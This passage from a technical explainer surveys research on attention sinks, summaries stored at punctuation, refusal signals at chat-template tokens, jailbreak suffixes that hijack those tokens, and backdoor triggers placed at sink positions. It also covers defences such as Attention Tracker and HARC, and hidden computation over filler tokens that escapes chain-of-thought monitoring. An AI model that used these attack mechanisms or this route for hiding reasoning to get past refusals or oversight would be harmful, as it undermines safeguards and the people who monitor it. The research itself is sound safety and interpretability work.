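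Softmax therefore creates the problem, and models learn a simple solution, which is to attend to a token that is always available. In a causal model, the first token works well because every later position can attend to it. Gates don't always improve a model. When Zhang and colleagues added them to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that generates text in parallel, its accuracy fell on most tests, for example from 59.5% to 52.9% on a test of common-sense sentence completion.

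### Why the first token cannot store the prompt

The causal rule limits what the first token can hold, however much attention it receives. Let h₀ be its vector when it enters the network. Since the first token attends only to itself, everything that the first layer adds depends only on h₀. The vector after the first layer, h₁, is therefore a function of h₀, and the same reasoning applies at every later layer:

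hₗ₊₁ = fₗ(hₗ)

Here fₗ stands for everything layer l does to a position that attends only to itself. If every prompt begins with the same start token, the first position has the same vectors, keys and values in every conversation, so a later position that attends to it always retrieves the same values. The later position's attention weight on the first position can depend on the prompt, but that information comes from the later position.

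In some models the first token varies. It can then hold its own identity, but nothing about the words that follow.

The argument also applies to any fixed opening of a chat template. In the weather example, positions 1 to 3 hold START, user and MESSAGE, which would be the same in any conversation that began with a user's message. These tokens come before the question, so they can't attend to it. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found strong sinks at the first three positions of DeepSeek-14B, which contained the start token and two tokens of the chat template. If the template is the same for every prompt, those sinks can't store anything about a particular prompt. In the weather example, END at position 8 is the first structural token that can carry information about the question.

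### Models in which every position sees all the others

The argument fails for models without causal masking. BERT's first token can attend to the whole input, and training requires it to gather content because the model uses its final vector to predict whether two paragraphs belong together. Clark and colleagues found that in the last layer, this token spreads its attention about as widely as if it attended equally to 49 tokens.

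Vision transformers have no causal rule either. They cut an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of the patches in DINOv2, a large vision model, had vectors several times longer than the rest. These patches mostly lay in uniform areas, such as a plain background, where neighbouring patches contained the same information.

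Darcet's team trained simple classifiers on single patches to find out what the long vectors held. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 42% of the time from ordinary vectors but only 23% of the time from long ones. Long vectors were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they were much better for recognising the whole image. On photographs of aircraft, a classifier identified the aircraft model 79% of the time from one long vector, compared with 17% from an ordinary one. The network had apparently discarded local detail in a few patches and used their vectors to store information about the whole image.

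The team then added registers, extra learned tokens that belong to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. The long vectors disappeared from the patches, and the attention maps became much cleaner. In 2025 Nick Jiang and colleagues got a similar effect without retraining. They found a small set of neurons responsible for the long vectors and moved the neurons' activity to an extra token while the model was running.

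It is less clear whether vision models need the information in their registers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found massive activations in only one of the four registers in a version of DINOv2. Replacing the registers' vectors with fixed averages hardly changed the model's accuracy at naming images. The paper concludes that registers act as learned biases, much like the first token in a language model. This is compatible with Darcet's probe results, because a probe can extract information that the model itself makes little use of. Those results alone therefore can't show that a register is a working memory.

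Diffusion language models such as LLaDA start with a sequence of blanks and fill it in over many steps, and every position can see all the others. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* that sinks in these models often move between steps. In LLaDA they settle on punctuation, spaces and end-of-text tokens. Hiding the sinks reduced performance only slightly, possibly because another token can take over when no position is special.

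Zhang and colleagues gave such models a permanent sink, an extra token that every position could attend to but that could attend only to itself. Like a causal model's first token, it therefore could not store any of the other tokens' content. Even without holding any content, the sink raised the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the sentence-completion test from 35.2% to 48.9%. Placing it at the end of the sequence worked about as well as placing it at the front.

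### Delimiters and sinks that form later

A delimiter in the middle of a causal model's input can attend to everything before it, so the architecture allows it to store information from the earlier part of the prompt. What it stores depends partly on whether, and at which layer, it becomes an attention sink.

Delimiters that develop massive activations in the early layers are poor candidates for hidden computation. Before those activations appear, the delimiters attend mostly to themselves, so they gather little information from other tokens. Afterwards, the rescaling step makes their vectors nearly identical. Sun and colleagues found that the directions of such vectors in Llama 2 7B differed before the amplifying layer but were almost the same after it. The smaller entries remain in the residual stream, however, and could matter again once the last layers cancel the large ones.

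Some sinks form much later. Wong and colleagues fed long mathematical solutions to models from 11 families and looked for tokens whose vectors came to point in almost the same direction as the first token's. In DeepSeek-14B, they found such tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one text. These secondary sinks behaved like ordinary tokens until layer 22, where the feed-forward network turned their vectors towards the sink direction. Their keys and values then shrank, and they began to attract attention. They remained sinks for 2 to 22 layers, depending on how strongly layer 22 had amplified them.

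Secondary sinks appear at tokens with little meaning, but most such tokens never become sinks. The model seems to determine in advance which ones will, since by layer 19 the vectors of future sinks already differed clearly from those of similar tokens. Secondary sinks also appear at about the depth where attention to the first token is weakest, so they may compensate for that weakness.

Only some model families have secondary sinks, mainly Qwen models and models built from them. These sinks are more common in Qwen2 models with extra mathematical training than in the ordinary versions. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the sinks support reasoning, but the evidence is only a correlation, and they have not tested whether removing the sinks changes the models' answers.

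The layers before a token becomes a secondary sink matter most for storing information. Until layer 22, the token's keys and values are of ordinary size, and it can gather information from thousands of earlier tokens. Those keys and values stay in the cache, so later tokens can still attend to them in the lower layers. Structural tokens that never become sinks do not have this limit, and researchers have found signals in the template tokens after the user's message that indicate whether the model will refuse the request.

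## What later structural tokens store and decide

A token can attend to everything before it, so a comma can hold a summary of the preceding clause, and the marker that closes a user's turn can hold a judgement of the whole request. As with the role probes, finding such information in a token's vector doesn't prove that the model uses it, so researchers also alter the vectors while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

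### Summaries at punctuation

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that models track whether a text is positive or negative mostly along a single direction in the residual stream. Positive and negative words move a token's vector opposite ways along it.

The team then looked at what happens at commas. In one set of short stories, John hates parties, Mark loves them, both receive an invitation, and the last sentence begins "John feels very". The model should prefer "nervous" to "excited". The researchers ran each story in two versions, with the likes and dislikes reversed, and copied selected value vectors from one run into the other. This method is called activation patching. They measured how much it reduced the gap between the logits of the two answers in Pythia-2.8b, a small research model:

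| Value vectors copied from the reversed story | Change in the gap (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase about each person, with its comma | −75 |
| The words of the phrase only | −38 |
| The commas only | −37 |

Two commas therefore mattered about as much as the phrases they followed. The researchers froze the attention weights during this test so that the model couldn't avoid the altered commas by attending to other tokens. The figures show how much information the model normally takes from the commas, but it might cope better with their loss if it could adjust its attention.

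Punctuation mattered more when the question was further from the phrases. When the question came soon after them, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15.

The same thing happens in ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Erasing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and erasing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Erasing random directions changed accuracy by less than a point. Guessing would score 50%, so erasing sentiment at the commas removed 18 of the 50 points above chance. Replacing each comma's entire vector with an average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, so the model used little besides sentiment from the commas for this task.

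In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether punctuation can stand in for whole segments of text. Their method keeps the cached keys and values of the first few tokens and the most recent ones, as StreamingLLM does, but also those of all separators, such as commas, full stops and line breaks. They compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retraining it.

| Method | Recent tokens kept | Maths problems (%) | Cache used (%) | General knowledge (%) | Cache used (%) |
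|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | all | 77.8 | 100 | 65.7 | 100 |
| StreamingLLM | 256 | 69.7 | 26.0 | 62.1 | 37.7 |
| StreamingLLM | 380 | 70.9 | 47.5 | 63.4 | 52.5 |
| SepLLM | 256 | 77.2 | 47.4 | 64.7 | 44.6 |

Keeping the separators preserved nearly all of the model's maths ability, but using about the same amount of memory to keep more of the recent tokens did not. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping one token at fixed intervals, to test whether any tokens scattered through the text would have helped. This did significantly worse than keeping separators. These two comparisons are better evidence that separators store information than the team's attention maps are, because a token can receive a lot of attention and contribute almost nothing, as sinks do.

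Chen and colleagues also trained models that could access distant text only through its separators. Their results show that a network can learn to store summaries in separators, but not that ordinary models do this.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, removed articles, commas and other minor tokens from the text itself. Scores fell on tests of general knowledge and long texts, even when the team removed only irrelevant tokens. This is weaker evidence that such tokens store context, since text without commas or articles also differs from the model's training text.

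### Plans at line breaks

A model can store a plan for later text at a line break. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". They split the model's internal vectors into features, each of which usually represents one concept. Features for the rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

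To test whether this was a plan, the researchers changed the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added the feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The earlier words of the line also changed, so that the sentence led naturally to its new ending. A reader of the transcript would see only a line break where the model held this information.

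### Refusal at the template tokens

The last structural tokens before a reply come from the chat template. In the weather example, these are END, START and assistant, at positions 8 to 10. The model computes the first word of its response from the assistant token.

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated how much refusals depend on these tokens. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and ran them through chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. When a request was harmful, some attention heads focused less on the request and more on the template. One head in Llama-3-8B, for example, shifted its attention from the noun "tea" in a harmless request to the template word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

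The team then patched value vectors from the harmless run into the harmful run, either at the words of the request or at the template tokens after it. A probe at the last position estimated whether the model was about to comply. Patching the template tokens in a few heads moved the model strongly towards compliance. In most models, patching the request had much less effect, even across many heads.

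The models' replies still depend on the request. In the second case, the template tokens kept the information they already held from the harmful words, which was enough to preserve most of the tendency to refuse. The experiment shows that when the models begin a reply, information about the request reaches them largely through the template tokens.

Leong and colleagues also patched the template tokens while the models wrote complete answers. The models complied about as often as they did under three known jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules), and sometimes more often. The difference was especially large for two Llama-3 models that had resisted the other attacks. An ordinary user can't alter a model's vectors, but the result suggests that a model can look robust while its refusals depend on a few token positions.

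### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a probe trained on these two groups may detect either whether a request is harmful or whether the model will refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the exceptions, where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

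The vectors of these exceptions grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request, so a harmful request that the model accepted resembled other harmful requests. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused, so the same request resembled others that it accepted. The study began after Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing, which also suggests that the template plays a role in refusal. People who run open-weight models with their own templates could therefore weaken refusals by accident.

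Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either to the vectors of a harmless request could make a model refuse it. But the two directions are quite different. They report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested what each direction represents by following a request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement.

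The test supports the claim about the harmfulness direction but is less informative about refusal. "No" was the correct answer for a harmless request, but it is also a word that the refusal direction might be expected to make more likely. In the team's example of a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction may therefore make refusal words more likely whatever the question, which would hide any effect on the model's judgement. Replying to a reader's related point, the team agreed that the direction may simply elicit refusal words.

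Measuring harmfulness at the last token of the request is also problematic because that token differs between requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the last token explained the readings along the harmfulness direction. A reading may therefore partly reflect whether a request ends in, say, a question mark or a noun. After a correction for the last token, readings from models trained in the same way still had an average correlation of 0.74, so the direction also picks up something else. Template tokens avoid this problem because they are the same in every prompt. The evidence for a refusal signal at template tokens is therefore stronger than the evidence for a pure harmfulness signal at the end of the request.

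### Attacks over several turns

An attacker can spread a harmful aim over several messages that each look fairly innocent. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) applied the same approach to such conversations, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three automated attack methods. The study measured harmfulness at the last token of the attacker's message. At the end-of-turn marker, it calculated a second direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, as a stand-in for refusal.

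The harmfulness direction distinguished attacks from harmless conversations better in later turns than in early ones. It generally worked best when the model's input contained the whole conversation as separate turns, rather than with the history removed or merged into a single message. The harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with the direction for success.

Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm, but they note that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly, which would make harm easier to detect whatever the attack did to the model. Because they changed no vectors, the study also can't show which signal determined the reply.

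Single-message attacks sometimes suppress the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the model to play a persona lowered only the refusal signal, automated rewording of the request lowered only the harmfulness signal, and hiding the request in computer code lowered both. With the first two kinds, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its harmful answer. The harmfulness signal can therefore be suppressed when the model reads a request and return only after the model has begun to comply.

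### Where refusal sits in the weights

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tried to locate refusal in a model's weights. They used two pairs of models, each with a safety-trained model and a matching one without that training, and copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other. They tested the hybrids on sets of 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

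| Weights copied | Refusals in the Qwen-based pair, three test sets | Refusals in the Llama pair, three test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Feed-forward networks | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |

The team copied the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately, in groups of four layers. Layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) gave the largest first gain in all six combinations of model and test set. Copying all the feed-forward weights also made the Qwen-based hybrid refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests.

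This can be true even though Leong and colleagues undid a refusal by changing only what attention heads fetched, because the two studies measured different things. Zong and colleagues measured which weights transfer refusal to a model that lacks it. That model may already have attention heads that carry information about a request to the template tokens, and so need only feed-forward weights that turn this information into a refusal. Feed-forward networks use the same weights at every position, so the transplants can't show where in the prompt those weights matter.

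The two results are therefore compatible, though nobody has shown that they describe the same mechanism. A direct test would use the safety-trained feed-forward weights of layers 8 to 11 only at the template positions, and the original weights everywhere else. If this hybrid model still refused, the two results would describe the same mechanism. If it refused only when the safety-trained weights were used at the words of the request, the model would have to detect harm at those words and pass the result to later positions.

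### Attacks that reach the template tokens

If a model's decision depends on a few fixed positions, an attacker only needs to influence the information that reaches them. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) showed this for attacks that append apparently meaningless text, found by automated search, to a harmful request. The main experiments used Gemma2-2B.

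The team took about 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one part of the sequence at a time from attending to the suffix. This technique, called attention knockout, uses the same masking that hides later tokens in a causal model. Nearly every attack failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix, but attacks failed only occasionally when the reply could not.

The suffix does more than make the model begin with a word of agreement. When the researchers supplied an agreeable opening themselves and repeated the test, blocking the same path still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

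They also ran the reverse experiment, replacing the attention outputs at the template tokens in 300 failed attacks with those from successful attacks on the same requests. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though their prompts hadn't changed. The path through the template tokens is therefore necessary for nearly all these attacks and sufficient for most of them.

Successful attack suffixes contributed unusually heavily to the last template token, while the harmful request contributed very little. Suffixes that worked on many different requests influenced that token most. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that weakening this influence at least halves the attacks' success with little harm to the model's usefulness. Attackers can also use the finding, since a search that favours suffixes with strong influence over these tokens produces more effective ones.

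### Attacks that use sinks

Attention sinks are another small target, because so many heads attend to them. Su and colleagues link sinks to hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) and to weaker robustness. Researchers have studied attacks that deliberately cause either problem.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model for a particular trigger to activate. In 2025, Bingqi Shang and colleagues studied backdoored models that appeared to have unlearned some knowledge until a trigger restored it. The backdoor persisted better when the trigger was at a sink position near the start of the input. This fits the causal rule, since every later token can read a trigger at the start.

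Yining Wang and colleagues made small changes to images that altered how image-describing models behaved at their sinks, causing the models to hallucinate things that were not in the images. This attack requires control over only an input, not over training as the backdoor does, so it is closer to indirect prompt injection.

### Detectors and training

A detector of harmful requests offers limited protection against prompt injection, because an injected instruction can look as harmless as a user's request to forward a file. In 2024, Kuo-Han Hung and colleagues proposed Attention Tracker, which looks for signs that the model has switched to following a different instruction. They found that the attention of certain heads moves from the original instruction to the injected one during an attack. The detector measures these heads' attention from the last token of the prompt to the original instruction,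 and raises an alarm if it falls too low.

This method requires no extra training or second model, but the operator needs access to the attention weights. It also relies on a side effect of known attacks, so an attacker who knows which heads the detector monitors could look for an injection that keeps those heads attending to the original instruction.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector for harmful requests, called Latent Guard, from the model's own harmfulness signal. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Latent Guard should do worse against attacks that suppress the harmfulness signal before the reply begins, such as the rewording and code attacks in Chua and colleagues' study.

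Leong and colleagues tried to make refusal less dependent on the template by checking for harm throughout the reply. A probe they trained on a template token could also detect harmful content in the model's reply. When it did, their system added the harmfulness direction to the model's vectors to trigger a refusal. This lowered the success rate of an automated rewording attack from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma-2-9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama-3-8B.

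HARC, Chua and colleagues' method, instead trains the model to produce both signals more reliably. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the vector at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction, and let p_ref be the corresponding value for refusal at a template token. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the level that both signals should reach. If m were 0.5, a request with a harmfulness signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0 + 0.4, and training would strengthen the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty pushes both signals down to zero or below. HARC applies the same rule to the average vector over the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that the model has a second chance to refuse.

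The table compares HARC with RepBend, an earlier method that changes the model's internal vectors more broadly:

| Model | Training | Average success of four attacks (%) | Success of the code attack (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RepBend | 7.8 | 29.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
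| Qwen-2.5-7B | None added | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | RepBend | 1.9 | 2.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

RepBend stops more attacks than HARC but makes the models refuse nearly every harmless request in this test, so HARC strikes a much better balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests. HARC helps least against the code attack, where the original model has little harmfulness signal for training to strengthen.

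The results only weakly support the idea that spreading the decision over more positions makes a model harder to attack. Versions of HARC that trained only the prompt positions or only the reply positions reduced successful attacks by about as much as the full method, although they differed in which attacks they stopped best. Training both mainly helped by making the model refuse fewer harmless requests. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who design their prompts around HARC, and someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

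## Computation across filler tokens

Filler tokens carry no information about the question. The usual example is a row of dots between a question and its answer. Models can store summaries, plans and decisions at commas, line breaks and template tokens, but that doesn't show whether these tokens help a model compute an answer. Researchers can test this more cleanly with filler tokens, because they can add as many as they like and check whether the answers improve.

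### More width but no more depth

Take a causal model with L layers, and let h(t, l) be the vector at position t after layer l. The model computes this vector only from the layer below:

h(t, l) = Fₗ(h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1))

Information therefore moves up one layer at each step from the question to the answer, so no route has more than L steps, however many filler tokens it passes through. M filler tokens add M positions to every layer. The model processes these positions in parallel, and later positions can use their results at higher layers.

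Suppose a 60-layer model has to add the atomic numbers of iridium (77) and bromine (35), and that recalling a number takes 20 layers and adding two numbers takes 10. The model can recall 77 at one filler dot and 35 at another, then fetch both at a later position and add them by layer 30, so it doesn't have to do both recalls at the answer position. But no number of dots would be enough for a problem that needed 70 layers of work in sequence. Writing down an intermediate result would help, because the written token enters at layer 1 and the model gets another 60 layers to build on it.

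Theorists have made this more precise using TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates, including gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that slightly idealised transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if they get enough blank tokens. Computer scientists think many problems lie outside this class, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. To solve those, a transformer would have to repeat some of its layers or write out its reasoning.

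In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that blank tokens let transformers with low-precision arithmetic solve problems that they otherwise can't. Their construction gives each gate and each wire of a circuit its own blank token. One transformer layer copies values along the wires and the next combines them at the gates, so two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. In an experiment, two-layer models with blank tokens learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, while models without them seemed unable to learn this. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training may not find them.

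In *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, Brendan Long (2025) compares filler to making a model's layers larger, and written reasoning to adding layers. A reply to the post points out that larger layers can still help with problems that look sequential. If a model can spread one step over many positions, it may finish that step in fewer layers, leaving more for the next. Some frontier models have over 100 layers, so they can do a fair amount of sequential work before writing anything.

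### From no benefit to some benefit

Language models answer better after writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The reasoning might help because of its content, or only because a longer text gives the model more computation. Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested the second explanation in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by replacing the reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought collected for each question. The dots gave no benefit. Sachan (2023) found the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*.

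Training could change this. In the same year, Sachin Goyal and colleagues pretrained a model with up to 50 special pause tokens before its answers, and its scores rose on tests of common sense and school mathematics. Adding the tokens only later in training gave mixed results.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, chose a task that suits parallel work. The model sees a list of two-digit codes and must decide whether any three add up to 00, when each digit position is added separately and nothing is carried. For the codes 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 73 and 27 add up to 90, and adding 10 gives 00. When dots are added as filler tokens, each dot can add one pair in one layer and check for a matching third code in the next. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot has a match. Without dots, the answer position has far more to compare,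 since a list of 12 codes has 66 pairs but 220 triples.

A four-layer model with 34 million parameters solved the task perfectly with dots. Without them its accuracy was low, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when its training data also included examples with the pair sums written out. It did not learn to use them from examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier results. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that their design did not rule it out.

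By the end of 2025, frontier models did benefit, with no special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer immediately after a problem, or after the problem and a count from 1 to some number. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. The table shows accuracy on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations:

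| Model | No filler (%) | Count to 30 (%) | Count to 100 (%) | Count to 300 (%) | Count to 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 56.5 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 52.2 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 11.0 |

Most of the gain came from the first 30 numbers. Repeating the problem worked about as well as counting for the strongest models, and better for weaker ones. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3, from 2024, so the ability had gone unnoticed for more than a year. But counting to 100 made no significant difference to DeepSeek V3 on these problems, and it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

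### Reading numbers from the dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to find out what they do with filler. They chose four tasks in which the model must work out at least one value that appears in neither the question nor the answer:

- **One fact:** add a given number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died.
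- **Two facts:** add the atomic numbers of two elements.
- **Letter:** give a letter from a name the model must first recall, such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state.
- **Equations:** find a value through a short chain of definitions, with some irrelevant variables mixed in.

Each prompt had five solved examples, then a question, the filler and the word "Answer". The filler was a row of dots, a count or the alphabet.

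| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler (%) | DeepSeek V3, filler (%) | Kimi K2, no filler (%) | Kimi K2, filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 54 | 72 | – | – |
| Two facts | 21.1 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Letter | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| Equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

Kimi K2 had slightly easier equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on the one-fact task, but accuracy was about ten points lower when the numbers or letters were scrambled. Filler before the question did not help. Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason, also improved, from 31% to 46% on equations. When the researchers asked it to write the filler itself, it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with a count to 25.

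The equation problems gained the most from filler in DeepSeek V3, even though their steps must be done in order. In one example, the model starts with 50 and has to compute 100, 79, 158 and 129 in turn. This is consistent with the depth limit. The model solved nearly a third of these problems without filler, so the whole chain can fit within its 61 layers. Extra positions may make individual steps, such as finding the right variable among irrelevant ones, more reliable.

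#### A relay through the filler

The filler changed where the answer position got its information. In DeepSeek V3, that position attended mostly to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler. Without filler, its attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, attention to the question in that layer fell to 3–4%, while 13% went to a row of 10 dots, or 18% to a row of 100. The dots attended to the question and to earlier dots. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from the question through the filler to the answer.

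To see what the dots held, they used the logit lens. After its last layer, a model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix, called the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with a vector from an earlier layer:

P(token | h) = softmax(U · RMSNorm(h))

Here h is the vector and U is the unembedding matrix. The result shows roughly which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. If "77" is the top-ranked token at a dot in layer 40, the vector there probably represents 77, even though the dot is the same token as every other dot.

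In the two-fact task, the first element's number appeared in the early dots and the second's in later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. With ten dots in DeepSeek V3, the sum was among the two strongest numbers in 21.7% of correct cases and 2.0% of wrong ones. In these wrong cases, the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them, which a reader could not have known from the transcript.

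On equations without filler, the intermediate values all formed at the answer position. With filler, they appeared across the dots, in the same order of layers. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The width argument predicts this pattern, since it holds that the dots spread a single pass over more positions and don't act as a silent chain of thought. The comparison used one task and averaged over many examples, so individual cases may differ.

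#### Swapping the contents of the dots

Brauer and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses the information held at the dots. For pairs of similar questions, they copied the keys and values at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. If the model uses this information, its answer to the second question should move towards its answer to the first.

On the one-fact task with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's predictions for the next token, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases. On equations, the donor's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th. The model's answer changed in 35% of equation cases but matched the donor's in only 6%.

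A further test copied only some of the dots and confirmed that the logit lens had found the right positions. In the two-fact task with 50 dots, copying the whole row raised the donor's answer by 70 places when the two questions differed in the first element. Copying only the 12 positions where the logit lens had found that element's number raised it by 65, and copying the other 41 positions raised it by 12.

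This is strong evidence that information in the dots affects the answer. But the dots rarely determine it alone, since the model usually kept its own answer or gave a third one. The swaps don't show how much of the gain in accuracy comes from this information.

#### Recovering the hidden values without knowing them

An auditor would not know which numbers to look for. Brauer and colleagues built a method for that situation, which needs no training and no correct answers:

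1. Apply the logit lens at every dot in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average score over many questions, which removes tokens that are always present.
3. Add up the remaining scores and keep the 50 highest tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model and ask what the first model was thinking about.

One list from the two-fact task included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93" and "5". Boron has atomic number 5 and neptunium has 93, so the second model could infer both hidden numbers from the list without being given the question.

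Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the second model, included the hidden value, or both values in the two-fact task, in its top two guesses in 82–94% of the cases that the first model had answered correctly. Without a second model, the two strongest candidates included the hidden value, or both values, in 35–85% of cases. When the researchers swapped in the list from a different question, the success rate fell to about 1%.

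The lower figures better indicate how clearly the numbers stand out. On the two-fact task with DeepSeek V3, the two strongest numbers were correct in 35% of cases. Sonnet raised this to 82%, but only to 36% when the list had only numbers. When the researchers kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, Sonnet still succeeded 39% of the time, presumably because it could work out some numbers from the names of the elements. Much of the success on this task therefore depends on related words that help Sonnet interpret the numbers. The equations had no such words, and both methods found the hidden value in about 82% of cases.

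### When filler helps without seeing the question

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, published in the same month, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested more models (13) and more kinds of filler (17), including prime numbers, animal names, US states and random strings. Each filler was the same for every question, so it could not contain a clue to the answer. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, nested arithmetic, and counting the variables in a piece of code.

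The study reports gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table gives results for several models that counted from 1 to 100, after ten solved examples:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler (%) | Arithmetic, filler (%) | Multiplication, no filler (%) | Multiplication, filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
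| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic is unreliable. The researchers could not stop the model from writing out its reasoning, which it did in about 90% of attempts with filler. They discarded those attempts, and the remaining problems were probably easier. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent written reasoning by supplying the start of the answer.

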